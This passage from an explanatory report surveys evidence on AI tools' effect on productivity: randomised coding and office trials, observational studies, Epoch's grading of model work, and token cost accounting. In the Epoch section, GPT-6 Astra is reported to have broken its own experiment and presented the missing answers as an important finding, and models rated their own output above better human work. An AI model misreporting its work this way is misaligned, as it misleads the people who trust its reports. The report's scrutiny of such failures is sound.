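The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. Across the three trials, using Copilot raised this number by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the trial with different people. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If someone ran 100 such trials and calculated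 an interval for each, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true effect.

| | Estimated gain in pull requests | 95% confidence interval | Estimate that ignores the random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 2% to 53% | 8% |
| Accenture | 18% | −19% to 55% | 53% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 54% | −30% to 138% | 2% |
| All three | 26% | 6% to 46% | 6% |

Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise estimates. Microsoft's trial therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the combined figure. The manufacturer's trial had the most developers but accounts for about 6 per cent, because its groups differed for only a few weeks.

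Accenture's own trial of an AI tool had no clear result, mainly because 320 developers were too few. The result is compatible with a large gain, no gain or a loss. Another Accenture trial collapsed when the company laid off 42 per cent of the participants. The estimate from the remaining data was a 39 per cent fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including that trial would lower the combined gain to 21 per cent.

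The last column of the table shows what the companies might have concluded without an experiment, by comparing the change among developers who started using Copilot with the change among colleagues who had not. At Accenture this method gives a gain of 53 per cent, which is larger than the experimental estimate and would have looked more certain, because its standard error is half as large. Developers there may have started using the tool just as they began a busy stretch of coding. At the other two companies the same method gives a much smaller gain than the experiment. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but a firm relying on this method could not know whether its estimate was too high or too low.

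Microsoft also had trouble maintaining a difference in Copilot use between its two groups. Only 8.5 per cent of the developers it invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5 per cent. But by April the control group was asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

Developers can submit more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, but Cui and colleagues argue that company norms keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code that Copilot users submitted. Accenture's results are more worrying. Copilot users there compiled their code (turned it into a runnable program) 92 per cent more often, but the success rate of those compilations fell by 17 per cent. They may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and compiling the code to see whether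 it worked.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real bug reports, new features and other jobs, averaging two hours each. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each job, whether they could use AI. Because the programmers defined each job before the toss, its result could not affect how they split up their work. Every programmer worked both with and without permission to use AI, so differences in skill between people could not explain the result.

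On jobs randomly assigned to allow AI, the programmers could choose whether to use it, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 per cent longer on these jobs than on those where AI was not allowed. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

The programmers had expected AI to save them time. For a job that would take an hour without AI, their forecasts implied about 46 minutes with it, but the measured effect implied 71. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 37 minutes. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, which would have meant 48 minutes. This general impression contradicted their own records, because the measured times came from what they had reported for each job.

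METR (2025) considered the evidence for this misjudgement stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero but is far from a 20 per cent saving. The misjudgement is a good reason to doubt surveys in which workers estimate the time AI saves them, even though the tools have since changed.

The slowdown was measured with models that are now several generations old. The setting was also unusual, because the developers knew their projects intimately and worked under strict quality standards on codebases averaging 1.1 million lines. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that many of these were specific to the setting.

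Other experiments from the period found that AI sped up other tasks. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 per cent, with a wide confidence interval. An earlier experiment had found a 56 per cent speed-up in writing a basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training, which would inflate that result.

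### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones took part, contributing more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time when programmers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, ten of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
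| Later trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data an unreliable signal. Some programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

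A trial that leaves out a single task that AI greatly shortens can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent of the time, and one task that AI cuts from twenty hours to two. With AI, the total falls from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54 per cent. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10 per cent.

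The second trial had other faults. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others struggled to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. The missing tasks support this, but programmers' reluctance to give up AI is weaker evidence, because the 2025 participants mistakenly thought it was helping them. People may find the work more pleasant with AI. One participant compared going without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. In a separate survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement,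 gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

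This pilot used a single task, one whose result a computer can time. It cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But many firms already use AI and want to know whether a more expensive model is worth the extra money. Trials that compare AI with no AI do not answer that question, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that all earlier randomised field experiments made that comparison.

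### Less email, as many meetings

The largest of these trials in ordinary office work covered 7,137 people at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms gave a random half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed both halves for six months using records that the programs log automatically, and reported the results in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*.

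The workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours a week less on email than the control group. On average, workers with access opened it in only 41 per cent of weeks, and a tenth never did. Dillon and colleagues estimated that people who used it in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 per cent of their email time. They attributed the whole effect to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

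A firm that buys a license for every employee should judge the purchase by the 1.3 hours, because it also pays for the unused licenses. If a firm pays by usage, the effect on actual users may be more relevant, as Cui and colleagues suggest for coding tools.

Regular users also gained four hours a week of uninterrupted time and may have finished documents 5 to 25 per cent faster. But they did not write significantly more documents, and their time in meetings did not change. Shortening a meeting, unlike answering email differently, takes the agreement of everyone involved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which analysed an earlier sample, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose significantly, so the average may hide opposite effects.

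Telemetry recorded when people opened an email, but not whether they answered it well or what they did with the time they saved. The trial therefore measured a change in how people worked, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked a clear measure of productivity. Use also varied between firms, from 6 per cent of weeks to 75 per cent. A person's firm predicted their use better than how they had worked before, which suggests that training or management matters, although the trial did not test either.

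### An AI agent in customer service

Randomised trials of agents are only starting to appear. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace. It involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. In the treatment group, an AI agent handled certain standard enquiries while a worker supervised it and took over when necessary. These workers handled their other chats themselves, and the control group worked without the agent.

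The agent shortened chats and made little difference to how often customers came back with the same problem. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat it handled. Workers usually rescued a chat when the agent had reached a technical limit. They did worse, and sent fewer messages, when the system passed them a customer who was already angry. Their pay for these enquiries depended on volume, with no bonus for quality, so they had little financial reason to try harder.

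Workers with an agent also gave more attention to the chats the agent did not handle, and switched away from them less often. Across all chats, Wang and colleagues found faster service and no material change in quality. A manager looking only at the agent's chats would have seen the drop in ratings and missed the benefit elsewhere. The comparison captured both effects because Alibaba had randomly assigned workers rather than individual chats.

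A trial that stops after the first task can miss effects that appear later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with a chatbot among 59 computer science students. Students using the agents were more productive at first, but they understood the resulting code less well, which made it harder for them to extend.

### Why a small trial cannot detect a 10 per cent gain

A manager might prefer to test a tool on one team instead of relying on research about other companies. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

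number in each group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ gain to detect)²

The trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 15.7, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

Before the Microsoft trial, developers in the control group completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, because many weeks had none and a few had several. To detect a 10 per cent gain, or 0.086 pull requests a week, a one-week trial would need 15.7 × (1.49 ÷ 0.086)², or about 4,700 developers in each group. A twelve-week trial would need about 390 if each week's output were independent of the last. In practice, some developers consistently produce more than others, which makes the comparison less precise unless the analysis adjusts for each developer's earlier output.

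Under the same assumptions, a twelve-week trial that split a team of ten into two groups of five could reliably detect a gain only if it was at least about 89 per cent. A year-long trial could reliably detect a gain of at least 43 per cent. If the tool had no effect on output, a twelve-week trial would still show a rise or fall of more than 32 per cent about one time in three. If the tool raised output by 10 per cent, the group using it would still produce less than the other group in 38 trials out of 100, and the manager might cancel the tool.

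Low take-up makes a tool's effect harder to detect. If only half the people offered the tool use it, a 10 per cent gain for users becomes an average gain of 5 per cent across everyone offered it, and the trial needs four times as many people.

Randomising tasks rather than people, as METR did, gets more information from each person. Judging by the width of METR's 2025 confidence interval, detecting a 10 per cent time saving would take a little over 1,000 two-hour tasks. Ten programmers who spent half their week on such tasks could finish in under three months. But they would have to time every task and do half of them without AI, and many programmers now refuse to work without it.

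### From a measured effect to a return

These trials show that AI's effectiveness can be measured, contrary to the idea that nobody knows how. They measured the effect of a particular tool on a particular kind of work over a particular period, and the better ones also reported how uncertain the result was. Cost is also little obstacle for a large company. METR's 2025 trial took about 490 hours of programmers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, not counting the researchers' time.

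Delay is a bigger problem. Microsoft's trial began in September 2022, and the paper analysing it is dated June 2025. Alibaba's trial of its agent ended in August 2024, and the results appeared in May 2026. A company can look at its own data much sooner, but it may not keep a control group for long. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left no group without it for comparison. It had done the same in February 2024 after testing an AI assistant on 5,940 new customer service staff, a trial described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

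The trials also measured pull requests, hours and ratings without comparing them with the cost of tokens. If a future trial found that an agent saved 10 per cent of a two-hour task for a programmer who costs $75 an hour, the saving would be worth $15. If the agent's work cost as much as the earlier forty-step task on Claude Fable 5.2, which was $4.65 with caching and $39.20 without, the firm would gain about $10 with caching or lose about $24 without it.

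Experiments can also randomise spending. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), researchers randomly varied whether coding agents had an enforced token limit and whether their instructions mentioned it. Some agents received an irrelevant sentence instead, as a placebo. Cost records could not have shown the effect of the limits, since a run can cost more simply because it goes wrong. A firm could test its own limits and effort settings in this way, without the problem of participants refusing to take part.

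It is harder to trace an effect through to profit. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms without random assignment, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 per cent but had no clear effect on finished work, partly because code review became a bottleneck. Such a bottleneck can also bias an experiment, because if programmers with AI submit more code, reviewers have less time for the control group's code, and that group becomes slower than it would have been without the trial. A firm can reduce this problem by randomising whole departments that do not share reviewers, but it will have far fewer departments than programmers to compare. A retailer with hundreds of similar shops could compare their profits, but most companies have no similar units to compare and only one profit figure for the whole firm.

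## What records of tools in use show

Few companies will withhold a tool from half their staff for months to measure its effect, but many introduce new tools in stages. Their ordinary records show how much work each office or team did before and after getting the tool. Analysts can use these records to estimate how much work people would have done without it, with no need for an experiment. The estimates are less trustworthy than those from randomised trials, because managers or workers decide who starts first, but they can cover thousands of people doing their normal jobs.

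### Comparing early and late adopters

Suppose the insurer gives its letter-writing tool to its northern office in March and plans to give it to its southern office in the summer. The table shows how many claims the average handler closed in a month.

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern office, with the tool from March | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Southern office, still without the tool | 76 | 79 | +3 |

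In April the northern handlers closed seven more claims each than the southern ones, but they were already four ahead in February. They also closed six more than they had in February, but the southern handlers improved by three without any tool, perhaps because surveyors' reports arrived faster in the spring. Economists subtract one office's change from the other's, a method called difference-in-differences:

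effect of the tool = (86 − 80) − (79 − 76) = 3 claims per handler per month

The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the offices and anything that affects both equally. It gives the right answer only if the northern office would also have improved by three claims without the tool. This is the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly because it concerns something that did not happen. If head office chose the northern office because February had been unusually bad there, the office would probably have recovered anyway, and the calculation would count that recovery as an effect of the tool.

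The insurer can check whether the assumption is plausible by repeating the subtraction for two earlier months, when neither office had the tool. The result should be close to zero. If the northern office was already improving faster than the other in the autumn, the method will overstate the tool's effect. Even a result near zero can't rule out another change in March, such as the arrival of a better manager.

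### Counting solved problems in customer support

Customer support suits this method because each worker handles many similar problems and the software logs when each one is resolved. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its support staff an AI assistant in stages. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, puts the number of staff at 5,179. The staff gave technical support to business customers in relatively long and complex conversations.

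*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that workers with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more problems per hour. Customers' attitudes also improved, and fewer workers left. New and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. *Generative AI in Action* describes evidence that the assistant spread the better workers' methods to everyone else, which would explain why the best workers gained little. A firm with an experienced support team can therefore expect a gain of less than 14 per cent.

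If a support worker costs $25 an hour, this 14 per cent rise in output is worth up to $3.50 an hour. At Indiana's token counts, that would pay for about sixty short chats on Claude Fable 5.2, so tokens would be a minor cost. But the firm gains the $3.50 only if another customer is always waiting, or if it can manage with fewer workers.

Even in customer support, the result depends on the job. *Generative AI in Action* reports a randomised trial at Alibaba of an AI assistant for new customer service staff. The assistant improved their conversations with customers but did not make them better at solving the customers' problems, and it disrupted the routines of the best performers. Alibaba's staff served shoppers, whose problems may be simpler than those of a business with faulty software, or may depend on a refund policy that no assistant can change.

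### Cursor in open-source projects

Software is harder to measure, because code that works today can be hard to change next year. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked the amount and quality of code in 806 open-source GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor. The study identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users can store with their code, and took the date of the earliest one as the adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

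He and colleagues chose 1,380 projects with no sign of Cursor as a comparison group. They matched each adopter with projects in the same programming language whose age and recent activity made them about equally likely to adopt it. They followed both groups month by month from January 2024 to August 2025. They built a statistical model using only the months without Cursor, predicted what each adopter would have done without the tool, and compared the prediction with what happened. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors they published.

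| | Average change after adopting Cursor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of lines that are duplicates | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +42% | +27% to +57% |

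Commits rose by about 55 per cent in the first month and 14 per cent in the second, then returned to roughly their old level, while warnings and complexity stayed high. A manager who judged the tool after six weeks would have seen a large rise in output, but after a year would have found the team working at its old pace on code that was harder to maintain.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted. They counted added lines afresh each month, but warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project. One burst of new code can raise both totals permanently, even if the code is of ordinary quality. When He and colleagues allowed for the growing size of each project, they found that complexity was only about 9 per cent higher than it would have been without Cursor, and they found no clear effect on warnings. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having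 more code.

He and colleagues offer two reasons why the gain faded. One is that more complex code slows later work, but they estimate that complexity would have had to rise several times over to cancel the whole gain. They think it more likely that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. They found that output stayed higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor configuration files. This is weak evidence because those edits are themselves commits, so the test selects months in which people were working on the project.

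Cursor may not have caused the whole burst, since teams may have adopted it just as a busy period began, as developers at Accenture may have done with Copilot. The projects passed the check on earlier trends, but that check covered the period from six months to two months before adoption, so it could not detect a burst that began in the month of adoption.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues, whose work He and colleagues cite, relied less on developers' choices. They compared software packages written in Python and R, and estimated that Copilot's arrival led to 18 per cent more new releases of the Python packages. Developers do not change a project's programming language because they expect a busy month, so this comparison avoids the timing problem. But the researchers did not know which packages used Copilot, and something else may have favored Python in the same period.

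The Cursor results may not apply to a company today. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can. Companies often require code review and testing, which could catch poor code before it accumulates. Some projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the study estimated Cursor's effect compared with common practice rather than with working without AI.

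The tools have changed a great deal too. Cursor's agent features appeared only in November 2024 and became the default the following February. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR described AI's abilities in research and development as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newer agents may write cleaner code, and a team can have them simplify old code. But they can produce far more code in a day, so a small flaw in each piece could still add up to a large maintenance burden.

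### Heavy users and merged code

Within a company, telemetry can link each developer's token use to the changes that colleagues reviewed and merged into the product. Comparing heavy users with light users can mislead. In this invented example, the figures are monthly averages per developer, and "before" means before the company introduced AI.

| | Changes merged before | Changes merged after | Token cost after |
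|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 9 | 12 | $1,500 |
| Light users | 5 | 6 | $150 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that heavy users merge twice as many changes as light users, but heavy users were already merging nearly twice as many before they had the tool. They may be more experienced, or work on a part of the product that needs many small changes, and busy people have more occasions to use AI. Heavy users went from 9 to 12 changes a month and light users from 5 to 6, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of heavy use is only two extra changes a month.

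Heavy users spend $125 on tokens for each merged change, but they spend $1,350 more than light users to get two extra changes, or $675 for each extra one. If their code also takes reviewers an extra half-hour per change, at $75 an hour, that adds $450 a month and raises the cost of each extra change to $900. If the team also has to redo two of the twelve changes because of defects introduced by AI, that cancels out the two extra changes.

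Suppliers hold much of the telemetry on AI use and have an interest in showing that heavy users do well, but not every result from their data is flattering. An analysis of Copilot's internal records, cited by He and colleagues, estimated a gain of only 6.5 per cent in accepted pull requests per project. That is far below the 26 per cent that Cui and colleagues found for individual developers in randomised trials, perhaps because only some of a project's developers use the tool.

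Conaway endorses a harsher claim from Adnan Masood, who wrote on the publishing site Medium in April 2026 that the teams with the largest token budgets often deliver only slightly more software, at ten times the cost. Conaway's employer, Google, sells AI models, so it has no obvious interest in promoting this claim, but the article gives no data for it. The comparison could also mislead in the opposite direction from the brochure. A team may have a large budget because its work is difficult, and it might have delivered much less without the extra tokens.

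Records of accepted code are more useful than token counts, but they cover only part of what a firm needs to know. Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, and projects accepted 84 per cent of them, according to He and colleagues. That rate is high, but it does not measure how long the reviews took or how many defects appeared later. Conaway suggests recording the cost of each accepted change alongside the share of code that developers must rework. A team that accepted poor code to lower its cost per change would then see its rework rise.

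Salesforce has proposed counting the tasks that AI completes, which it calls Agentic Work Units. This comes closer to measuring results than counting tokens does, but Salesforce sells AI agents and decides what counts as a unit. A customer would need to check a sample of the units before treating the total as evidence of value. Conaway prefers the example of Starburst, a data platform company that judges its use of AI partly by how quickly it resolves incidents.

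### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone

OpenAI has tried to estimate how much delegated work its agents complete. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research tasks that its staff gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of these tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long each would probably have taken a person.

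| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presented the lower figure as a failure rate of 75 per cent. That goes too far, because a task that needed human help was not necessarily a failure. An engineer who corrects one line and accepts the rest may still have saved several hours.

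A firm can use such rates to decide what to delegate, whereas two tasks with the same token count may have very different chances of success. If the firm ignores partly useful attempts, the calculation is

expected gain = success rate × value of the time saved − cost of checking − cost of tokens

If a programmer costs $75 an hour, an AI tool that succeeds at a three-hour task saves $225. Each attempt costs $10 in tokens and half an hour of checking, worth $37.50. The expected gain is about $4 at March's success rate of 23 per cent and $56 at October's 46 per cent. Doubling the success rate raised the gain thirteenfold because the cost of an attempt stayed the same.

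In this example, the cost of checking matters more than the cost of tokens. If checking took a full hour, the firm would need a success rate of about 38 per cent to break even. At 25 per cent, the rate for code that serves models, it would lose about $29 per attempt. Switching to a cheaper model could reduce that loss by at most $10.

OpenAI's rates describe the tasks its staff chose to delegate. The rates would rise without any improvement in the agents if staff learned to avoid jobs that agents handled badly, and would understate any improvement if staff grew more confident and delegated harder jobs. OpenAI also sells these agents, although a company interested only in promotion would probably not have published the 25 per cent figure. Other firms may see lower rates because their staff know less about the models and few firms can match the median OpenAI researcher's AI use, which comes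 to $2,400 a day at list prices.

### Grading AI's work as if an employee had done it

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used tasks from its own work to test whether models could replace its staff. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Reviewers graded the output against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

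Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every one of these results, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The results therefore do not mean that the models could do 65 per cent of Epoch's work. The criteria a model meets may also be the easy ones. Models could suggest promising research topics, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

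Usage logs can miss errors, so somebody has to read the output. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A usage log would have recorded a finished experiment and a written report. A manager who trusted the report could have made a bad decision that cost far more than the tokens.

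Epoch did partly automate one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch also removed that task from the test, so the average score understates how useful the models are to Epoch. If the group removes each task that models master, the score could stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general ability. A firm that chose between them by the index alone would have missed this 17-point difference. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, so a firm might already use them for some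 work it would otherwise outsource.

The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a firm that wants to save money on checking should be wary of using a model to grade its own output.

OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the shorter tasks alone, while no model met Epoch's standard on any task. The two results are compatible. OpenAI's staff picked tasks they thought worth delegating, and many had a clear end point, such as noticing that a training run had gone wrong. Epoch chose parts of its regular work, including some that call for taste and judgement, and expected results that needed no correction. Epoch's test is also small, and another organisation with different standards might have accepted some of the work.

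A firm can apply Epoch's method to its own AI use. Accenture, for example, could ask reviewers to judge whether each of 100 randomly chosen PDF conversions was accurate enough to use. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 17 hours. The share of usable conversions in the sample would usually be within ten percentage points of the share among all the firm's PDF conversions.

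## Linking AI spending to business results

Accenture could review 100 PDF conversions to learn how many were usable, but the review would not show what they cost or which projects needed them. To learn that, a firm has to trace its spending from a supplier's invoice to a finished piece of work. Consultants sell help with this as "tokenomics", which McKinsey likens to FinOps, the established practice of managing cloud computing bills.

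### From an invoice to a finished task

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing department wants summaries of its suppliers' contracts. An AI agent writes them and a paralegal in the legal department checks them. A full record of one summary, with invented figures, would look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Log | 38 requests to one model, all in the same session |
| Tags | Purchasing department, contract summaries |
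| Charge | $4 in tokens, billed to purchasing |
| Result | Accepted after 18 minutes of checking, which cost $15 |
| Former cost | One hour of a paralegal's time, $50 |

The log is easiest to keep if all requests pass through a gateway, a program that sits between the firm's staff and its AI suppliers. For each request, the gateway can record the time, the model and the number of input, stored and output tokens. An agent makes many requests in one task, so the firm also needs a session number to add up the requests for each task.

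Labels connect the cost of each AI request to a purpose. *Agent Token Chargeback*, an unsigned online guide, proposes labelling every request with the business unit, use case, agent, session and model, and having the gateway reject any request without labels. That is strict, but employees who had to sort a month of unlabelled requests afterwards would be guessing what each one was for.

With tags in place, the firm can introduce chargeback, billing AI costs to the team or project that incurred them. Under showback, a gentler version, the firm reports each team's costs without charging its budget. Accenture moved towards chargeback in October, when it began paying only $29 a month for each employee's use of Claude and left projects to cover the rest, according to Stan's *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month* (2026).

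Charges can be somewhat arbitrary even when the log is complete. On Claude Fable 5.2, storing a 100,000-token policy manual costs $1.00 and each later reading costs 2 cents. If two departments share an agent, the one that happens to use it first pays fifty times as much for the same manual.

The last two entries in the table, acceptance and former cost, don't appear on any supplier's invoice. The firm usually records acceptance in another system, such as the one that tracks contracts or code changes, so it needs to use the same task number in both. It has to measure the former cost before it introduces the agent, because afterwards few people still do the work the old way.

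### A hundred contract summaries

If the paralegal rejects a summary, she writes a new one herself for $50. The average cost of a summary is then

$4 + $15 + (share of attempts that fail × $50)

This is less than $50 only if more than 38 per cent of attempts succeed, because 19 ÷ 50 = 0.38. For 100 summaries:

| | 70 succeed | 30 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $400 | $400 |
| Checking | $1,500 | $1,500 |
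| Rewriting failures by hand | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Total with AI | $3,400 | $5,400 |
| All 100 by hand | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Result | Saves $1,600 | Loses $400 |

The supplier's invoice is $400 in both cases. Checking costs nearly four times as much as the tokens. At a success rate of 30 per cent, free tokens would only bring the firm to break-even. If the paralegal could check each summary in nine minutes instead of eighteen without missing errors, the $400 loss would become a $350 gain.

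A simple way to track this is the cost per accepted result, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that pass. Including checking, it is $27 at the higher success rate and $63 at the lower one, so the agent costs less than the $50 only at the higher rate. Counting only tokens gives $6 and $13, which makes the agent appear much cheaper than $50 at both rates.

Chargeback can produce the same mistake. Suppose purchasing pays for tokens and for every summary a paralegal writes by hand, but nobody bills it for checking. At a success rate of 30 per cent, purchasing spends $3,900 instead of $5,000 and reports a saving of $1,100. The legal department, however, has spent $1,500 worth of its time on checking. Purchasing would want to keep the agent at any success rate above 8 per cent.

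The table also helps to judge model routing, which sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. A smaller model that costs 50 cents per attempt would save $3.50 in tokens. But each percentage point of success is worth 50 cents per task, so a fall in the success rate from 70 to 63 per cent would cancel the saving. A manager who looked only at the token bill would still report a cut of almost 90 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a model that costs $10 per attempt would be worth buying if it succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

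### Complete records, no counterfactual

These calculations all depend on the $50 estimate of what each summary would have cost without AI. Suppose the suppliers switched to a standard contract in the month the agent arrived, so a paralegal could write a summary in half an hour. One hundred summaries would cost $2,500 by hand. With the agent succeeding 70 per cent of the time, they would cost $2,650, because failures would be cheaper to rewrite too. The firm would be losing $150, but if it still used last year's $50, it would report a saving of $2,350.

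Before using AI, the firm may also have summarised only its 20 largest contracts. The other 80 have no earlier cost to compare with, so the firm has to estimate what those summaries are worth. If a usable summary is worth $20 and nobody rewrites the failures, each attempt costs $19 and produces $14 of value on average. More precise records of token spending would not correct either mistake.

The gateway could also send a random tenth of contracts to a paralegal, which would give the firm an up-to-date figure for the cost of doing the work by hand. If the agent really saves $16 per contract, this would cost the firm $160 for every 100 contracts. Ten contracts are too few for a precise estimate, but at 100 contracts a month, the paralegal would have handled 120 after a year.

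Tokens that serve customers can be easier to link to a result. BCG's *Managing AI Token Costs* treats tokens for internal work as an operating expense, but counts tokens used in a product or customer interaction as part of the cost of goods sold, so spending on them directly reduces gross margin.

Lan Guan of Accenture described such a case to Estrada. A retailer put an AI recommendation engine into a handful of pilot stores and received a monthly cloud bill in the millions, mostly for tokens. Sales were rising, she said, but the retailer had not anticipated the cost. It could have estimated how much of the rise came from the engine by comparing the pilot stores with similar stores without it over the same months. If the retailer keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods, it needs $8 million of extra sales to cover a $2 million bill.

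Accenture says in *AI is on your P&L* (2026) that it can measure the return directly when agents automate a defined process, because it knows how much human effort the process took before and after. A before-and-after comparison has the weakness just described, but it may be good enough for steady, repetitive work. Accenture admits that value is "harder to isolate" in open-ended use, such as an employee consulting an assistant throughout the day, and that methods for measuring it are still being built. This partly supports the Tom's Hardware headline that no one is sure how to measure AI effectiveness, though only for open-ended use.

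### Where companies get stuck

The September survey in the Tokenomics Foundation's *State of Tokenomics, September 2026* (2026) drew 472 responses, two fifths of them from technology and software companies. It asked how confident they were about two parts of the chain:

| | Not at all | Slightly | Moderately | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what they spend on AI | 20% | 28% | 39% | 14% |
| Linking it to a result their finance chief would accept | 39% | 34% | 17% | 9% |

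Of those who were very confident that they could see their spending, only 25 per cent, or about 16 companies, could show a measurable result. The exact share is uncertain with so few companies, but better cost records did not solve the problem for most of them. Proving value was the most common challenge, named by 43 per cent, while only 7 per cent named the level or complexity of prices.

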